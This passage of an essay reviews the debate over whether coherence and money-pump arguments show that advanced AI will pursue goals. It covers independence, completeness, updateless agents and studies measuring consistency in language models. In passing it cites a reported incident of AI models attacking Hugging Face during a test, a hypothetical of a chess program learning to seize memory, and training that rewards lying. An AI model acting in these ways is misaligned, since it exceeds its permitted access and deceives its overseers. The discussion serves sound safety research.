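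Whether this amounts to having complete preferences depends on how much of the agent's behaviour one looks at. An agent that swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the egg minus a dollar acts as if the album were worth at least as much as the egg. A complete ranking fits everything it did. But if the same agent is offered only the album and the egg minus a dollar, with no history, it may take the egg minus a dollar. No single ranking fits both choices, because the egg minus a dollar would have to be at least as good as the album, and the album at least as good as the egg, which would make the egg minus a dollar at least as good as the egg. If the agent always chose the album in such cases, a complete ranking would fit. An agent following the policy can therefore show incomplete preferences in its behaviour without loss, but it won't necessarily do so. Bales also concludes that the argument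 from avoiding exploitation fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive for modelling advanced AI.

### Agents that violate independence

The economist Peter Hammond gave the classic argument for independence in 1988. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents his result, an agent must satisfy the axiom if it meets two conditions. It must carry out the plans it made before the uncertainty was resolved (dynamic consistency), and its choice at each point must depend only on what is still possible (which decision theorists call consequentialism). An agent with the preferences that Allais defended cannot meet both conditions, because it wants the switch at B before the coin flip but wants it at A if the game continues.

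Suppose the agent looks ahead and plans around its own later choices, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. It leaves the switch at A and keeps its cents, but ends up with the gamble it likes less. Now someone offers to lock the switch at B for one cent, on top of the cent for moving it. If the agent prefers the gamble at B by more than two cents' worth, it pays for both. It could have had the same gamble for one cent by moving the switch and leaving it there, so the other cent bought only protection against its own later choice.

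*On The Independence Axiom* originally presented foresight as a defence against money pumps. Thornley pointed out in a comment that an agent that makes a needless payment, like the one for the lock, is already a money pump. The post's author agreed and added a note saying so.

The post puts more weight on resolute choice, a theory that the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan and keeps to it. It pays one cent to move the switch to B and leaves it there if the game continues, so it doesn't need a lock. It gets the gamble it preferred at the lowest available price. But after the coin flip it has to turn down a guaranteed million for a 90% chance of five million, although it would take the million if it faced that choice without an earlier plan.

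Gustafsson argues that this doesn't work. If the agent still prefers the certain million after the flip, it is choosing against its own preference by following the plan. If it has changed its preferences to suit the plan, it has given up the ones it was supposed to be defending, and in his words "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The agent also can't simply make itself unable to deviate, because that would be an extra option, like the lock, and someone could charge for it. Gustafsson's objection is stronger here than against Thornley's policy, which only chooses between options when the agent prefers neither.

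The post's author replies that a preference can be about the whole course of events and stay the same throughout. The example is an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth and never reconsiders that aim. The example is doubtful because readers questioned whether such an investor violates independence at all. When gains compound, the investor makes the same bets as an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

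Scott Garrabrant, a researcher known for his work at MIRI, had made a more general case in a 2022 comment that the post quotes. Every argument for utility that he knew of assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about how things would have gone otherwise. An "updateless" agent keeps caring, and judges its policy across all the possibilities it started with, including those it now knows did not happen. In the Allais game, it still counts the branch in which the coin ended the game, so after the flip it still prefers to have the switch at B. It neither acts against its preferences nor revises them, so it avoids Gustafsson's dilemma. Gustafsson would presumably call it irrational to care about possibilities that are gone, but that is a further premise about what an agent may care about, and it does not follow from the goal of avoiding losses.

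The same premise appears in the money pump that Elga and Gustafsson constructed for people who dislike unknown odds. In it, an agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would rather bet on tails than on no such life existing. It is about to learn whether the answers "match", meaning either heads and life or tails and no life. If they match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on life, so the agent no longer cares which it has. If they do not match, a bet on life pays the same as a bet on tails, and a bet on no life pays the same as a bet on heads. If the agent then likes tails better than heads, it likes the bet on life better than the bet on heads. If it instead likes heads at least as much as tails, it likes the bet on no life at least as much as the bet on tails. So at least one of its original preferences will disappear whatever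 it learns.

Suppose this is the preference for heads over life. The agent holds a bet on heads with a small fee attached, and after learning the answer it may swap this for a bet on life with no fee. It foresees that it will swap, which now looks to it like a mistake, so it pays another small sum to keep its bet and avoid hearing the answer. It could have kept the bet without paying the extra sum by hearing the answer and then declining to swap.

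Elga and Gustafsson's proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns the answer, so it does not cover someone who refuses to name a single price for a bet because their preferences are incomplete. For that case, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's argument for completeness, which Thornley's policy blocks. They also assume that once the agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on the possibilities consistent with what it learned. They consider this undemanding, but an updateless agent does not satisfy it and could keep its bet on heads after hearing the answer.

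## Whether maximizing expected utility implies pursuing goals

Even if every advanced AI can be represented as maximizing expected utility, the argument about AI risk still needs a reason to think that such an AI would pursue goals in the world. Rohin Shah objects that the representation implies almost nothing about what the AI will do. He does not formally define "goal-directed", but uses it in roughly its ordinary sense of acting to bring about particular future outcomes.

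### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah starts from a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history up to the present. For any policy, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. Over a hundred steps it scores 100, however events turn out, and each departure from the policy lowers the total by 1. No agent can score higher than 100, so the policy maximizes expected utility for this U.

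One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. U gives it a point for every twitch and would give it none for fetching a battery instead. Another is an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". This agent might accept every bad trade it is offered, since "accept" begins with A. It would lose nothing by U's standard, because U gives no weight to money.

Shah concludes that knowing an AI is intelligent, or that it fits some utility function, is not enough to infer that it has goals. He thinks an intelligent twitching robot is possible in principle. It could predict the world very accurately without its predictions affecting how it twitches. He "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build one, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI, not about intelligence. He allows that people may well build goal-directed systems for other reasons.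 He also expects that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. In later comments he said that people were likely to build goal-directed agents, in his view, and that progress in deep reinforcement learning had moved him toward thinking so.

The same reasoning applies to the common fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a small error might be assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which would not be catastrophic. Small errors are dangerous when the function describes a goal, such as human welfare, and a powerful system pursues the wrong version of it.

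Shah later added a thought experiment about a universe without chance, in which the AI can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But with no lotteries to compare, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have nothing to apply to, which leaves little more than transitivity. It would be very strange if so little were enough to show the AI will take over the world.

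### Preferences over states and over histories

Whether an agent has lost anything depends on what its preferences are about. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent cares only about which state it is in, it has lost $150 and is back where it started, but if it cares about whole histories, it may have wanted the tour. In a more familiar case from Grace, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without being money-pumped by the airline.

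The essay's examples suggest preferences over states, but Ngo shows that such preferences leave out some goals that seem sensible. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment isn't enough to determine whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. In another example, which Ngo credits to Shah, a musician wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Most people's moral views are also partly about how they act, not only about the resulting state.

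Preferences over histories can express all of these goals, but any behaviour is consistent with some such preferences. An observer sees only one history, and some ranking always puts that history at the top. Ngo considers this a decisive objection to using preferences over histories to predict behaviour.

Even preferences over states restrict behavior less than they seem to. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. Nobody returns to exactly the same state, either, because the traveller who comes back to San Francisco is older and has memories of Berkeley. To call someone's choices circular, an observer has to decide which differences to ignore, and no theorem determines which ones. Ngo recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He has since added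 a note saying that he stands by the post's overall argument but is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell avoided these problems by stipulating that the agent has values over a final state. For example, suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other, and only the room it ends up in matters. If its policy is to stay where it is, it ends in the first room when it could have reached the second, and vice versa. This policy is optimal from every starting point only if all three rooms have equal value, so only complete indifference fits this robot. A robot that always goes to the third room, however, fits a simple preference for that room.

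Coherence therefore rules out some behavior once someone has specified what the values are about and excluded indifference. But Shah's utility function would still give the highest score to a robot that stays put, because it assigns utility to the act of staying. A result that assumes values are about final states cannot show that an AI will have such values.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, proposed a less drastic restriction in the comments on Ngo's post. He grouped histories as the same outcome whenever no optimization process would favor one over another. Nothing that shapes an AI is likely to favor one random pattern of robot twitches over another, so both patterns count as the same outcome, and no utility function can single out the one the robot followed. This fits Yudkowsky's reasoning, in which a training process or a programmer removes incoherence because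 it counts as a loss by their standards.

The proposal rules out Shah's exact construction but not a similar one. A utility function that assigns 1 to every history of harmless twitching and 0 to everything else still fits the robot's behavior. Excluding that function requires arguing that no training process would produce an AI that values twitching. That is very plausible, but Ngo replied that once the argument depends on facts about which goals to expect, coherence adds little to it.

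### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On her reading, the coherence arguments start with an agent that has goals and show that expected utility is the right way to model it. The essay supports her reading, since Yudkowsky first stipulates that Robert, the hospital administrator, cares only about how many lives he saves, and then works out what Robert's choices imply. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky intended it.

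Kosoy's reading makes the essay defensible, but the argument about AI risk then needs another reason to expect AIs to have goals. She agrees that the coherence arguments don't provide one. She expects goals because a generally intelligent AI builds its own model of the world, and any good enough model will show that resources and survival are useful. Shah's counterexample was Google Maps, which finds plans that help people without seeking anything for itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model that its makers supplied. That difference is real, but an AI's model could show that resources are useful without the AI seeking them. Kosoy's stronger point is that an AI that only makes plans may still be dangerous, because people who carry out its plans without being able to understand them have become an extension of the AI.

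In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez tried to recover the connection between utility and goals by proposing that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximizer. A program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict the twitching robot. Another program could model the entire world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and look up which of them Shah's function rewards, but it would be far longer and predict nothing more. In contrast, a person can predict a chess program much better by asking what they would do if they wanted to win than by trying to compute its code by hand.

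Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to a definition that depends on what the observer knows, but it has less force against Fernandez's other version, which is based on the shortest program that predicts the system. A layman's ignorance doesn't change the length of that program. The definition separates chess programs from twitching robots, but the question at issue is whether an AI more intelligent than people will be classed with the chess programs. Fernandez thinks it will, but left his reasons to another post.

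### Pressure on incoherent agents

Grace argues that even if any behaviour could be coherent, we can still learn something about behaviour from coherence. An observer may be able to invent a utility function for an agent, but what matters is the preferences that produce its actions. If those preferences conflict, the agent or its makers have a reason to change something, and its behaviour will change too.

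Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can no longer go in the morning. If the bot wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these wishes differently in each comparison, it has something to correct. One could instead say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

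Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it began. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. It now wastes less, so it pursues the same things more effectively and looks more goal-directed. She concedes that the pressure to become coherent may be weak. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature with nothing like preferences may not be under such pressure.

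In the discussion under Grace's post, Ngo said his difficulty with this was that nobody can say what the internal preferences are. He compared utility to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Real people can also die of too much damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a points system could still be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that nobody should try to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to build an AI, without an account of the concepts and desires inside it.

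This is a serious problem for a theory of how AIs think, but Grace's prediction can be true without such a theory. The gym bot's user can see that they are paying more and getting less, and complain, without knowing what a preference is.

Shah accepted much more of her argument. Grace distinguished between weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) and strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that it makes sense for coherence to push an agent from the weak condition towards the strong one, though neither of them knew how strong that push is. His objection was to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, and he thought it at best questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, suggested replacing "imply" in the title of Shah's post with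 "entail", because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make likely", and the post now has that title.

### Training that grades outcomes

In the second half of 2026, a defender of the essay reopened the debate in a comment under Shah's post. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, usually grades results, so an AI that trades in circles will score badly. Training would remove a preference for histories with circular trades long before the AI could do anything impressive, even though one can imagine an AI that places infinite value on such histories. The commenter cited the attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a cybersecurity test, which Booth (2026) reported that July in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

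The main reply was that this is a good argument, but that it adds the very premise Shah had found missing. To conclude that an AI would be dangerous, one must show first that it cares about outcomes, and then what a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will do. Training that grades outcomes is a reason to believe the first part. The replier strongly expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of a proof left open a possibility that could be important for making them safe. If coherence is defined as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes, then it implies goal-directedness, but only because the definition already includes it.

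The reply is right about the logic, and the defender is right about circular trades, but it is unclear how much else training removes. Training penalizes a preference over histories only if acting on that preference lowers the score. An AI that dislikes lying while it works will lose that dislike if lying earns better marks, but if honest methods do just as well, outcome grading gives no reason for the dislike to disappear. Developers can also grade the steps an AI takes, and this may instil preferences about how to act.

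Training on outcomes also doesn't settle how far an AI's goals extend. A chess program can play at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves, so its search will never include hacking its opponent's computer. But a commenter under Shah's post described how even such a program might learn to acquire resources. Suppose it searches so many positions early in the game that the machine runs out of memory, and the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search more deeply and win more often, so training reinforces the habit, even if the program has no information about the other programs. The example is hypothetical and depends on a programmer failing to cap the memory, but it shows how rewarding results could produce behaviour that looks like resource-seeking in a system that has no such goal.

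### Consistency in language models

Researchers have begun to measure different kinds of consistency in real models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 written descriptions. They fitted a statistical model to the choices, in which each outcome has an average utility with some random variation around it. It fitted larger language models' choices better, and the chance of finding a circular preference fell below 1% in the largest. They also asked about lotteries, and found that a lottery's utility was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in more capable models.

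This is close to the essay's sense of coherence, since money pumps exploit circular preferences and badly valued gambles. A model's answer can depend more on which option comes first than on what the options are, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This is a reasonable way to estimate an underlying preference, but the weakness is that it can hide an exploitable one. If a model always picks the first option, the combined answers look like indifference, yet someone who controls the order could put "swap and pay a cent" first in every round and collect a cent each time.

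The choices were also mostly statements about hypothetical outcomes. A model may rank 500 descriptions of outcomes consistently and still do little to bring any of them about. In the study, larger models more often gave their highest-utility outcome when answering open-ended questions, but answering a question is very different from carrying out a plan.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues, working with Anthropic, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and separated consistent errors (bias) from errors that vary from run to run (variance). They called the proportion of error due to variance "incoherence", and found that it rose across the tasks they measured as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and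 in several settings larger models were more incoherent.

Because incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. For example, a model with 8 units of error from bias and 2 from variance has an incoherence of 20%, while a better model with 1 unit of each has an incoherence of 50%.

Measuring incoherence by the variance in a model's errors also has little to do with coherence in Yudkowsky's sense. A customer who makes the same circular series of pizza trades every time would count as perfectly coherent, because the error never varies. So would a robot that twitches identically in every run. The results bear more directly on goal-directedness, because a model that fails at long tasks in a different way each time does not appear to be pursuing one fixed goal. But a model that competently pursued a different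 goal in each run would produce the same high variance.
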